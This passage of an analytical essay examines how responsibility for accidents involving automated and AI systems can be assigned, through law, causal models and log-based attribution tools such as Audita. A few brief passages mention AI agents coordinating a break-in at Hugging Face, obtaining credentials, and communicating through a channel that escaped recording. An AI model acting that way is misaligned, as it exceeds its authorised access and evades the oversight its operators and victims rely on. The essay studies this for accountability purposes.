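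When many people contribute to an accident, it is hard to blame individuals, but if they all work for one firm, the firm can still answer for it. Even the York study had to enter "Uber" for every engineering decision, because the NTSB did not name the people who made them. The company was easy to identify, though. It had employed all of them and could have compensated the family, changed the software and explained itself in court.

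The problem can be harder when several firms are involved. At the warehouse junction, A and B are both easy to identify, but each can correctly say that its own decisions would have been safe with a different partner. Thompson's test still works if the investigator applies it to each company, checking whether A knew that other firms' messages might take longer than half a second and whether B could have found out how much distance the truck needed to stop. If the answer is yes for either company, that company bears some blame for not asking.

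### Machines that learn

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible only for what they can know and control. A machine that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

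The argument depends on what a person must be able to predict to be blamed. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot foresee each bite, but we can blame them for letting it loose. Similarly, a firm that cannot predict how a machine will behave knows this when it decides to release it. Matthias's gap then covers only cases where releasing the machine was a reasonable risk but it still did harm. Such cases exist, but people have always had to deal with accidents for which nobody deserves blame.

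Learning also did not cause the Tempe crash in the way the argument requires. Uber's engineers chose to have the software drop Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, wait one second, and hold back the brakes. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits the argument better, since OpenAI had probably not imagined hundreds of agents dividing up a break-in. But one of its teams had watched agents use an improvised message board in May, so by July the company had information it could have acted on.

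A different worry is that people will start to blame the machines. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) asks whether anger at an AI system could ever be fitting, and concludes that we are right to treat such systems as objects rather than as people who owe us an answer. On this view, AI does not undermine our practice of holding people responsible. The argument rules out blaming the AI system, but leaves open whether anyone else can rightly be blamed.

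### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias treated several problems as one. They point out that bureaucracies and companies created gaps before any machine could learn, and that a car may now combine a manufacturer's automation, another firm's digital systems and a third firm's machine learning, all under rules from several agencies. They distinguish gaps in four kinds of responsibility:

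- Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing. There is a gap when everyone involved in an avoidable crash has a legitimate excuse.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor cannot do this if she relied on a diagnosis from software that she does not understand.
- Public accountability is the same duty for public bodies towards citizens. It weakens when an agency relies on a private company's system that it cannot examine.
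- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. Engineers who look only at technical benefits may not notice that they have it.

The distinction is useful because closing one gap can leave the others open. Uber's settlement compensated Herzberg's family but did not explain to the public why Uber had thought the car was safe enough to test. Arizona could not explain this either, because it had never asked Uber for a safety plan.

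The facts also fit a gap in active responsibility. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and nobody whose only job was to assess the risk of road tests. Macrae adds that drivers and other staff could not halt testing if they had a safety concern. However, I hesitate to call this a gap in the same sense as the others.

Uber clearly should have prevented foreseeable deaths, and anyone could have identified it as the party that failed to do so. Its failure is better described as neglect than as a case where it was unclear who was responsible.

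### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

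Vasquez fits the description in part. She was the last person who could intervene and the only one a court punished, and Uber had given her a task people are known to do badly. But she did have control. She could have braked at any time, she had trained for such situations, and she gave up a chance to intervene by streaming a show. Elish's idea is more useful for explaining why the blame stopped with Vasquez than for arguing that she deserved none.

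The Tupolev crew over Überlingen is a clearer case, because their manuals were so contradictory that the crew could have broken a rule whichever instruction they followed.

### Supply chains

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) look at how companies now assemble AI systems from each other's services. A shop's chatbot might run on one firm's model, in a second firm's cloud, with a third firm's filter. The whole chain produces the result, but each company can see only part of the chain. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see.

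*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the company at the end of such a chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, probably for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several firms' products are used together, as with the truck and the forklift. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes the documentation of who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

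This account fits Tempe poorly, since Volvo and Uber both knew that the emergency braking was off. It fits Anthropic's tests with Irregular much better because, according to Anthropic, neither company knew that the test machines could reach the internet. More disclosure would have helped with the tests, but in Tempe no party had both the duty and the power to stop the cars until a replacement for the braking was ready.

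### Do contracts and regulation make the gaps?

A sceptic can reply that these gaps appear where contracts and regulators have left duties unassigned, and close when someone assigns them, so they are not a deep problem about machines. The Tempe crash supports this view. If Arizona had required a safety plan, with a named manager and an active emergency brake, Uber would have had duties that a court could enforce. Ryan Conmy and colleagues propose something similar for engineers. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, would have to show that every role connected with a risk had been identified, as far as possible, and that each role's contribution to the risk had been reduced.

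But a duty is useful only if its holder can carry it out, and one that exists only on paper can make matters worse. Uber had assigned a duty to the safety driver in advance, which gave the company someone to blame without making the road much safer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The last three resemble Ashby's conditions for a controller. By the paper's standard, the duty to keep drivers attentive belonged at least partly to Uber, which had the camera, the recordings and the power to put a second person in the car.

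Assigning duties also requires someone to foresee the hazard and know who will be involved. A warehouse owner can write a rule for A and B, but the designers of an agent that deals with strangers online cannot sign a contract with each stranger beforehand.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to what they call legal solutionism, because lawmakers can make sure that somebody pays without making anyone at a company think harder about safety. This is a sound warning against relying on compensation alone. The objection is weaker against rules that require a company to explain its decisions or name a person in charge, because such rules also address the moral and public gaps.

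### Product liability in the European Union

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, a person who suffers injury or certain other losses can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

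This avoids much of Matthias's problem, because the manufacturer's liability does not depend on having predicted what the machine would do. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. An entirely new kind of failure could therefore still leave the victim without compensation.

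Courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product in question. A worker hurt at the warehouse junction could therefore argue that the truck was defective because its maker should have expected slow messages, and that the forklift was defective because its maker should have expected a truck that needed quick ones. Showing that each machine met its own specification would not settle whether either was defective.

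The worker would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, mostly from records that belong to the companies. But once the worker has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the worker has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

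Under these rules, a company that withholds its logs may lose the case for that reason, which reverses the usual advantage of owning them. Only individuals can claim, however, so a company whose systems an AI agent has damaged needs another legal basis. The directive also deals mainly with those who make and supply products, so a claim that a firm ran a sound machine carelessly falls under national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

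### When one company cannot pay

If several businesses are liable for the same damage under the directive, they are liable jointly and severally. The victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

For example, suppose an injured worker's damages are €1.2 million, and a court finds three companies liable: A, which made the truck, B, which made the forklift, and C, which supplied B's message software. Among the three, the court assigns half the liability to A and a quarter each to B and C. B then goes bankrupt and pays nothing. Many legal systems would divide B's €300,000 share between A and C in proportion to their own shares, so A would pay an extra €200,000 and C an extra €100,000.

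| | A pays | B pays | C pays | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three solvent | €600,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €1,200,000 |
| B insolvent, separate liability | €600,000 | €0 | €300,000 | €900,000 |
| B insolvent, joint liability | €800,000 | €0 | €400,000 | €1,200,000 |

Under separate liability, the worker loses €300,000 because of a bankruptcy they could do nothing about. Under joint liability, A and C bear that loss, and if A also went bankrupt, C would owe the whole €1.2 million despite being only a quarter at fault.

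This can be harsh on C, but C can protect itself better than the worker can. It can check that its partners are insured before dealing with them, or refuse to connect to a machine whose owner is uninsured. Joint liability gives separate owners a reason to care about each other's safety. The incentive is weaker among strangers, because a truck's maker cannot vet every company whose machines the truck might encounter.

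Not every legal system makes this trade-off. Arizona has largely abolished joint liability, so a defendant there usually pays only its own share. The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree by contract not to recover compensation payments from that firm, but the victim can still claim from either company.

### Duties before an accident

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It puts most duties for a high-risk system on the provider, usually the company that developed it. Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information. A provider and its component suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider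 needs. Many free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement. Companies that use the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The written agreements address the accountability horizon directly, and the oversight rule would rule out the worst crumple zones if companies took the word "authority" seriously. But both are among the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed. They also follow the supply chain from component to product to user. A and B supply nothing to each other, so these provisions would not require them to agree on a message delay.

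Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns duties by function. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for the way the vehicle drives itself. A person on board who has to be ready to take over, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drove itself. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. Withholding safety information from the authorities or falsifying it is a crime, and the maximum sentence rises if someone dies. Under a 2018 act, a victim can claim from the insurer of a car that was driving itself, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever else is liable.

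This scheme addresses Elish's concern more directly than the European laws do, because it relieves the person in the seat of blame for how the software drives. It would not have protected Vasquez, however. The immunity covers only authorised vehicles, and Uber's car was a prototype on test, so a British safety driver in her place would still legally have been the driver. The old rule therefore still applies during testing, when the software is least reliable.

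When two authorised cars from different firms collide, each firm answers for its own car and has no power over the other's. Both cars need the government's authorisation, so the government could require them to follow a common rule when they meet. A pavement delivery robot like the one in West Hollywood would probably fall outside the scheme, which is for vehicles meant for roads. If such a robot and an authorised taxi collided, a company would already have accepted responsibility for the taxi's driving, but responsibility for the robot would depend on the general law of negligence and on whatever its owner had promised.

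## Can responsibility be divided by calculation?

When a court assigns one company half the liability for an accident and two others a quarter each, it usually has no formula for those fractions. Computer scientists have proposed several, some based on a causal model of the accident and others on a record of the messages the machines exchanged. A formula would help most when thousands of messages had passed between machines with different owners, because no judge could weigh them all and each owner would have a reason to blame another.

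### Where the but-for test fails

Most analyses of causation begin with the but-for test, under which X is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without X. The test works for the truck and the forklift at the warehouse junction. Either a faster message from company B or a slower truck from company A would have prevented the collision, so the slow message and the truck's speed were both causes.

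Suppose a worker is clearing a jam from a conveyor belt that either company's system can start. Both systems send a start command at the same moment, and the belt injures the worker. Either command would have started the belt without the other, so neither company is responsible under the test.

The test also fails when one command pre-empts another. If A's command starts the belt and B's arrives a second later, only A's command did any harm. But B's command would have caused the same injury anyway, so the test clears A.

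Omissions raise a different difficulty. Suppose a supervising program should have stopped the belt but did not. An analyst can ask whether stopping it would have prevented the injury, but the answer is the same for anyone who could have done so, including a visitor standing near the emergency button. To distinguish the program from the visitor, the analyst needs a rule about whose job it was to stop the belt.

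### Actual causes

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" that keeps the but-for question but lets the analyst ask it under changed circumstances. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set it out and build on it. The analyst first writes a causal model, which consists of variables (such as whether each command was sent and whether the belt moved) and equations for how they depend on each other. X is then a cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

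- X and the harm both happened.
- The analyst can change some other facts so that the harm depends on X. With those changes in place, the harm must still happen as long as X does, even if any of the steps between X and the harm go back to what they actually were.
- X includes nothing superfluous. A worker's sneeze does not become a cause by being listed together with the command.

In the case of the simultaneous commands, the analyst supposes that B had sent nothing. The injury then depends on A's command, so A's command is a cause. By the same reasoning, B's command is also a cause.

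The second condition also rules out the pre-empted command as a cause. If A had sent nothing, the injury would depend on B's command. But B's command would lead to the injury by starting the belt, which it did not actually do. When the analyst resets that step to what actually happened, with A still sending nothing, the belt stays still and nobody gets hurt, so B's command fails the condition.

This result requires a model with a variable that records which command started the belt. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Both throws count as causes in a model that records only who threw, but only Suzy's does if the model also records whose rock hit the bottle. Experts working for A and B could therefore apply the same definition correctly and still disagree because they chose different variables.

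### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern use the definition of a cause to assign each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before a given voter's vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6.

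For the two simultaneous start commands, the analyst has to remove one before the other becomes decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. At the junction, either company alone could have prevented the collision, so each has a degree of 1.

The degrees add up to 2 at the junction and 6 in the close election, rather than 1, so nobody could use them directly to split a bill. They also shrink as more parties join in, which is a numerical form of the problem of many hands. If a thousand machines each sent a start command that was enough to move the belt, each would have a degree of 1/1000.

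The measure matches some human intuitions. A survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the responsibility of members of a group playing a counting game. The degree-of-responsibility measure predicted their judgements better than a simple but-for model. However, a game is very different from an injury claim, and a court may have reasons to depart from intuition.

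Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, the responsibility a party could have expected to bear, given what it believed or should have believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but no marksman knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Similarly, if A's engineers should have expected one claim in five to arrive too late for the truck to stop, A's degree of blame for a collision would be 0.2. The definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which Chockler and Halpern say seem necessary for moral judgement.

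### Shares that add up

A Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total among the parties. The analyst imagines correcting the parties' behaviour one at a time, notes how much each correction reduces the loss, and averages each party's reductions over every possible order. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply this method to teams of agents that make a series of decisions together, dividing the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it got.

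If the injury at the conveyor cost €100,000, correcting only one of the two commands would save nothing, and correcting the second as well would save the full amount. Each company's correction comes second in half of the possible orders, so each company bears €50,000. If the junction collision cost the same, the first correction would save the full amount and the second would save nothing more, so each company would again bear €50,000. The shares add up to the total cost in both cases, but unlike the degree of responsibility, they don't distinguish the junction collision, which either company could have prevented alone, from the conveyor injury, which neither could.

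More seriously, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that an agent's Shapley blame can rise when the agent behaves better. Suppose the warehouse scores a day's work as follows.

| | Forklift's claims arrive late | Forklift's claims arrive promptly |
|---|---|---|
| **Truck drives fast** | 0 | 10 |
| **Truck drives slowly** | 1 | 1 |

With a fast truck and late claims, the team falls 10 points short of the best score. The method assigns 0.5 points of this gap to the truck and 9.5 to the forklift, because prompt claims alone would have closed it. If A slows its truck to avoid collisions, the team's score rises to 1 and the gap falls to 9. But prompt claims alone would no longer help, so the method splits the gap equally and the truck's share of the blame rises to 4.5. A company that wanted to minimize its blame would therefore keep its truck driving fast.

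The Banzhaf index, which is related to the Shapley value, gives equal weight to every combination of other parties, and its shares can add up to more than the loss. If correcting any two of three machines would have prevented a €90,000 loss, the index assigns €45,000 to each machine, or €135,000 in all. The Shapley value assigns €30,000 to each.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both faults, but the total blame it assigns is less than the loss. They also require that an agent not receive more blame merely because the analyst is unsure how it behaves. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The rule is useful when one owner's logs are missing, but it would also give an owner a reason to lose logs that it expected to show its own fault.

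*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a later paper by the same group, argues that a method for attributing responsibility should consider how many actual causes an agent takes part in and whether the agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), also from this group, uses a tree search to find actual causes with less computation.

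The 2021 framework assumes that the agents cooperate towards one shared score. Separate owners would first have to agree on the numbers in a table like the one above, and A may value fast deliveries more than B does.

### Naming the culprit from a log

Other researchers skip the causal model and have a language model read the log of a failed task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems of AI agents. Human annotators marked which agent was responsible for each failure, at which step, and why. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best early methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

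Scores have improved since. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3 per cent for agents and 50.0 per cent for steps, after a filter removed irrelevant parts of the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error spreads from step to step before assigning blame. Its method scored 74.1 per cent for agents and 32.8 for steps on 58 logs from a hand-built system, and 66.7 and 50.0 on 126 logs from automatically generated systems. The averages, weighted by number of logs, are about 69 and 45 per cent. On the automatically generated logs, random guessing finds the right step 19.1 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three original methods did.

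The best methods therefore miss the step at least half the time. That accuracy may be good enough for an engineer deciding where to look first, but it is far too low for assigning liability.

Part of the trouble may be that the question assumes a single answer. In Who&When, the correct answer for each failure is one agent and one step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead proposes a benchmark that allows several perspectives on the same failure. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the annotators had not blamed that agent.

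### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen, of Duke University, designed Audita to grade the responsibility of everyone involved in an accident instead of naming one culprit, using records that the parties cannot secretly alter. The conveyor accident can illustrate its steps.

Each machine signs every message it sends with a secret digital key. The message states the command, the earlier messages it acts on, and the intended change, such as "the belt runs". The system rejects commands that cite no earlier messages. At regular intervals it computes a short digital fingerprint of all the messages so far, and the owners, insurer and regulator each keep a copy. If anyone later changes or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the saved fingerprint.

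After an accident, an operator defines the harm as a condition that can be confirmed from the record, such as "a person was touching the belt while it moved". The program then follows the citations back from that condition to all the messages that led to it.

The next step, which Du and Chen call the production gate, checks whether each command's intended effect happened and contributed to the harm. Before any what-if questions are asked, this step excludes a start command that arrived when the belt was already running.

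The program then grades the remaining commands using a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition and a formula based on Chockler and Halpern's. Two simultaneous start commands get 1/2 each. A missing halt command can get a grade only if a register of duties names someone who had to send it. In Du and Chen's pre-emption cases, the command that caused the harm gets a grade of 1, whereas Suzy's throw got only 1/2 because Billy's rock was right behind it. Methods from the same tradition can thus give grades that differ by a factor of two on a textbook case.

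Audita tests each possible cause by replaying the events without it, and discards the cause if the risk of harm does not fall.

The verdict has four parts, taken from the law of negligence: duty (which duties applied to each party), breach (whether the party broke one), causation (whether its conduct made a difference), and harm (how bad the result was). Either breach or causation can be present without the other.

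| | Broke a duty | Broke no duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Was a cause** | Culpable | Involved but not culpable |
| **Was not a cause** | In breach, but cleared of the outcome | Cleared |

### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen tested Audita on two sets of failures. The first came from a team of language models (a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the answers and a verifier) working on school mathematics problems, some with deliberately planted faults. The second, CulpaBench, consists of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents with structures such as pre-emption and omission. They measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the correct ones.

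| Method | Mathematics team | CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model naming one culprit from the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without its duty register | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that never saw the correct answers to the mathematics problems did slightly better, at 0.159. It judged agents only by whether they followed their duties, so it did not blame a solver that reasoned consistently but made an honest mistake.

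In 138 of the 145 mathematics failures, the correct verdict was that a solver shared responsibility with the aggregator that should have caught its error. No method that names a single culprit could have described these failures correctly. The language models also blamed someone in all 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer, while Audita blamed no one.

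Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench shows that the program accurately implements its theory of responsibility. Because Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from that same theory, the score cannot show that the theory divides responsibility fairly. The benchmark's incidents are simulations based on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those records contains a harm with two independently sufficient causes, the case in which graded responsibility differs most clearly from the but-for test. Eleven of the 42 involved an omitted safeguard, so Audita's handling of omissions may matter more in practice.

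Audita's lead over Shapley values also depended on the models in the team. With the smallest model tested, Audita had the larger error, at 0.111 compared with 0.041 for Shapley values. On the Who&When logs, which cannot be replayed, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases. The benchmark's original methods, using the same language model, identified the right agent in between 41 and 51 per cent.

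The results on tampering are stronger. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis assigned fault to an innocent party in all 450 attempts. In the signed record, the forgeries failed verification and the result did not change. Deleting messages made the result less precise, but the stated range always included the correct value.

An insider with a valid key can still make an innocent party a cause of harm. For example, B could program its forklift to do something dangerous whenever A's truck sends a routine message, which would make that message a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks of this type, the innocent party's causal grade rose to 1 every time. Audita named the attacker in each case and never found the innocent party culpable, because that party had broken no duty.

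### Three assumptions

Audita's guarantees depend on three conditions, and separate ownership makes each harder to meet.

The first condition is that someone can replay the events exactly, with the same software, settings and random choices. A company that uses another firm's AI model over the internet usually cannot do this, because the provider may change the model or run it slightly differently. In that case, Audita repeats the replay many times and reports how certain the result is. With exact replay, the calculation took about one second for eight interacting candidates and 62 seconds for 14, roughly doubling with each added candidate.

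Secondly, all influence between the parties must pass through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside it, Audita missed 15.7 per cent of the responsibility, though it still assigned no blame wrongly. In some accidents, Audita would have almost nothing to grade. The taxi and the delivery robot in West Hollywood had no known link and affected each other only through their movements. OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through a service meant for installing software.

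The third condition is that nobody steals a signing key. The agents in that attack obtained Hugging Face credentials, so a similar group might be able to obtain a signing key. A message signed with a stolen key would count against the key's owner.

Even a perfect record would not solve the problem of mismatched clocks. Citations and receipts show that the forklift's claim came before the truck began to brake, but not how long the claim took to arrive.

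### Liability among suppliers

*Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of a manufacturer that has paid for an accident and wants to recover the money from the suppliers of its parts. In a model of the system, the analyst replaces parts with versions that behave as their written specifications require, and looks for the smallest sets of replacements that would have prevented the failure.

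In the example, a car brakes with a force of 420 units when anything above 250 is dangerous. The speedometer and the radar each read 10 units too high, the braking coefficient is 8 too high, and the control unit adds 10 units of force by mistake. Correcting any two of the first three errors prevents the failure, but correcting the control unit's error never helps, even along with one of the others.

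The method then calculates how far above the limit the force would stay if everything in a successful set except one part were corrected. For the speedometer, this is 130 units when only the radar has been corrected and 170 when only the coefficient has, an average of 150. The radar also averages 150, and the coefficient averages 130. Dividing each average by their total of 430 gives the speedometer and the radar about 35 per cent each and the coefficient 30 per cent. The method assigns no share to the control unit's supplier, although its part was also faulty.

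These shares add up to the whole, like Shapley values, but take much less computation because the method considers only small sets of parts. Aryan and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 randomly generated systems of each size from 5 to 14 parts. The results usually agreed. With sets of up to three parts, the shares differed substantially in at most 7.3 per cent of cases for any system size, though it is unknown whether real cars resemble these random systems.

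A manufacturer could write the method into its contracts before anything goes wrong, when no supplier yet knows whether it will gain or lose from it. The analyst needs only to test how a supplier's part responds to inputs, without seeing its code.

However, the method never assigns liability to a part that meets its specification. In the junction collision, the truck and the forklift both met theirs, so the method would find no cause and no liability to divide. It works for component faults but not for accidents in which the specifications are incompatible. Aryan and colleagues leave flaws in the manufacturer's design to future work. A and B also have no contract with each other that could include the formula.

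### What the calculation leaves out

A STAMP analyst looks for the safety constraint that nobody enforced, often because someone did not act or a rule did not exist. A program that starts from recorded messages cannot find a missing action or a missing rule unless someone has specified what to look for.

*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018) presents a formal model that separates the parts that caused an event from the people or companies that knew about a part and could have corrected its behaviour. The paper applies the model to the Tempe crash, which was still under official investigation, and lists Uber, the safety driver and Volvo as parties that might have to answer for it. It does not list Arizona, but the NTSB later found that the state's weak oversight had contributed to the crash. The model could have included Arizona,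 but only if someone had thought to add it.

Duties have the same effect in Audita. Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their cases fixed and changed only the standard of duty, and the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of them. At the junction, if the register requires B to deliver a claim within two seconds, both A and B complied and nobody is culpable, but if the limit is one second, B is culpable. The program cannot choose between these limits, and a STAMP analyst would report the missing one-second limit as the main finding.

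At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had two conflicting standards, one that gave priority to TCAS and one that gave priority to the controller. Audita could produce a precise verdict under either standard, but it could not discover the conflict. Replaying the last fifty seconds would not reveal it, because the contradiction was between two documents and not in any message that someone sent.

Du and Chen reply that Audita should feed into a blame-free analysis such as CAST, not replace it. They think the same record can help investigators learn from an accident and give courts and insurers evidence of who did what. They also say that the verdict is an input to human judgement and does not apportion legal liability.

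I think this reply is right about the record, because a signed record with copies held by rivals would be a great improvement on logs that one party controls, whatever method investigators used to interpret it. The reply is less convincing about the verdict, because once a program has given B a grade of 1 and called it culpable, B's lawyers will concentrate on the grade, and B's engineers may say less about how the two-second specification came about.

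It would be better to do the control-structure analysis first. The responsibilities and constraints from an STPA could then become Audita's register of duties. For the junction, A and B would have to agree beforehand that claims must arrive within a second. A reliable clock would then be almost enough to determine whether B had broken the agreement.

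## Does control-structure analysis find more than other methods?

An STPA has to find the duties that matter if a program like Audita is to judge companies by them. Researchers have compared control-structure analysis with other methods by applying several methods to the same past accident, or by using them to look for hazards in the same design. Most of these comparisons cover a single accident or system, with one or two analysts for each method. They suggest that control-structure analysis finds some things other methods miss, and often explains causes in more detail, but also misses things the others find.

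### Three analyses of the Grayrigg derailment

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger and seriously injuring 30 people. It had run over a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. The bars holding these rails apart had failed one after another. Five days before the derailment, a manager who had volunteered to do the routine inspection forgot to check the points, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

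*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) analysed the derailment using STAMP, AcciMap and a version of the Swiss cheese model that Australia's transport investigators use. AcciMap, which Rasmussen introduced in 1997, is a chart with six levels, from government at the top to equipment and surroundings at the bottom. The analyst places decisions, events and conditions on these levels and draws arrows to show how they influenced each other.

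All three methods led the analysts to look beyond the forgotten inspection to the railway's management and regulator. The AcciMap and Swiss cheese analyses each fitted on one chart that was fairly easy to read, but neither showed much about who controlled whom or how missing feedback had affected managers' decisions. The STAMP analysis covered both, but it spread over several documents that a non-expert might struggle to follow. It also drew boundaries by responsibility, which is useful when an accident involves several owners. Network Rail was responsible for the points, and a separate company, Alstom, was responsible for the condition of the train.

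The STAMP analysis took about twice as long as either of the others. Underwood and Waterson attributed this to its extra steps and its need for more information about the system. They thought AcciMap would take about as long as STAMP if the analyst also drew one diagram of the people and organisations involved and another of the communication between them. They concluded that the Swiss cheese model was still viable, and that STAMP might suit researchers better than investigators working under time pressure.

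The study's design limits what it can show about extra findings. Underwood did two of the analyses and Waterson did the third, and they discussed their disagreements to consensus, so some of the similarity between the results may come from the analysts. They also worked entirely from the official investigation report, which did not contain enough information to fill AcciMap's top level or to establish whether Network Rail's reorganisations since 2002 had made the railway more dangerous. CAST is supposed to change the questions investigators ask witnesses, and nobody can test this by rereading a finished report.

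Stanton and colleagues compared eight methods on the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level of the system, from the equipment to government policy. The team recommended AcciMap, which also rated best against their theoretical and practical criteria. To their credit, they did not recommend the one method Stanton had helped to create. But they acknowledged that the theoretical criteria came from Rasmussen, who created AcciMap, and they rated practicality by their own judgement, so the ranking is best read as the opinion of experienced users.

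### How far do two analysts agree?

It is difficult to credit findings to a method if they depend heavily on who does the analysis. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four published analyses of the 2014 sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causal factors in the two STAMP studies overlapped by 65 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the two AcciMap studies. The overlap between a STAMP study and an AcciMap study was as low as 8 per cent.

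An accident can have many real causes, and each method may lead analysts to different ones, so the low overlap between methods does not establish which one was right. The percentages are also less exact than they look. A 2017 conference version of the comparison gave different figures, 61 and 31 per cent, which suggests that deciding whether two analysts have named the same factor is partly a matter of judgement. With only two studies for each method, one unusual analyst could change the result.

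*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, compared CAST, AcciMap and a newer method called AcciNet. Agreement was only weak to moderate for all three methods, but people using CAST agreed with each other significantly more than people using the other two. The methods did not differ clearly in how consistently people repeated their own analyses.

CAST is probably more reliable because its procedure is more detailed, which is also how Filho and colleagues explain their result. But analysts who follow the same steps can overlook the same cause, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. Testing whether they are right requires a reference analysis to compare their results with. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues ran such a test in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* and concluded that more research was needed to show that the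 methods work before people could use them with confidence.

None of these researchers created STAMP, which makes their support for it more credible. But they are a small group, and Waterson co-wrote the Grayrigg study, the *Sewol* study and both of Hulme's, so the results of those four papers are not fully independent.

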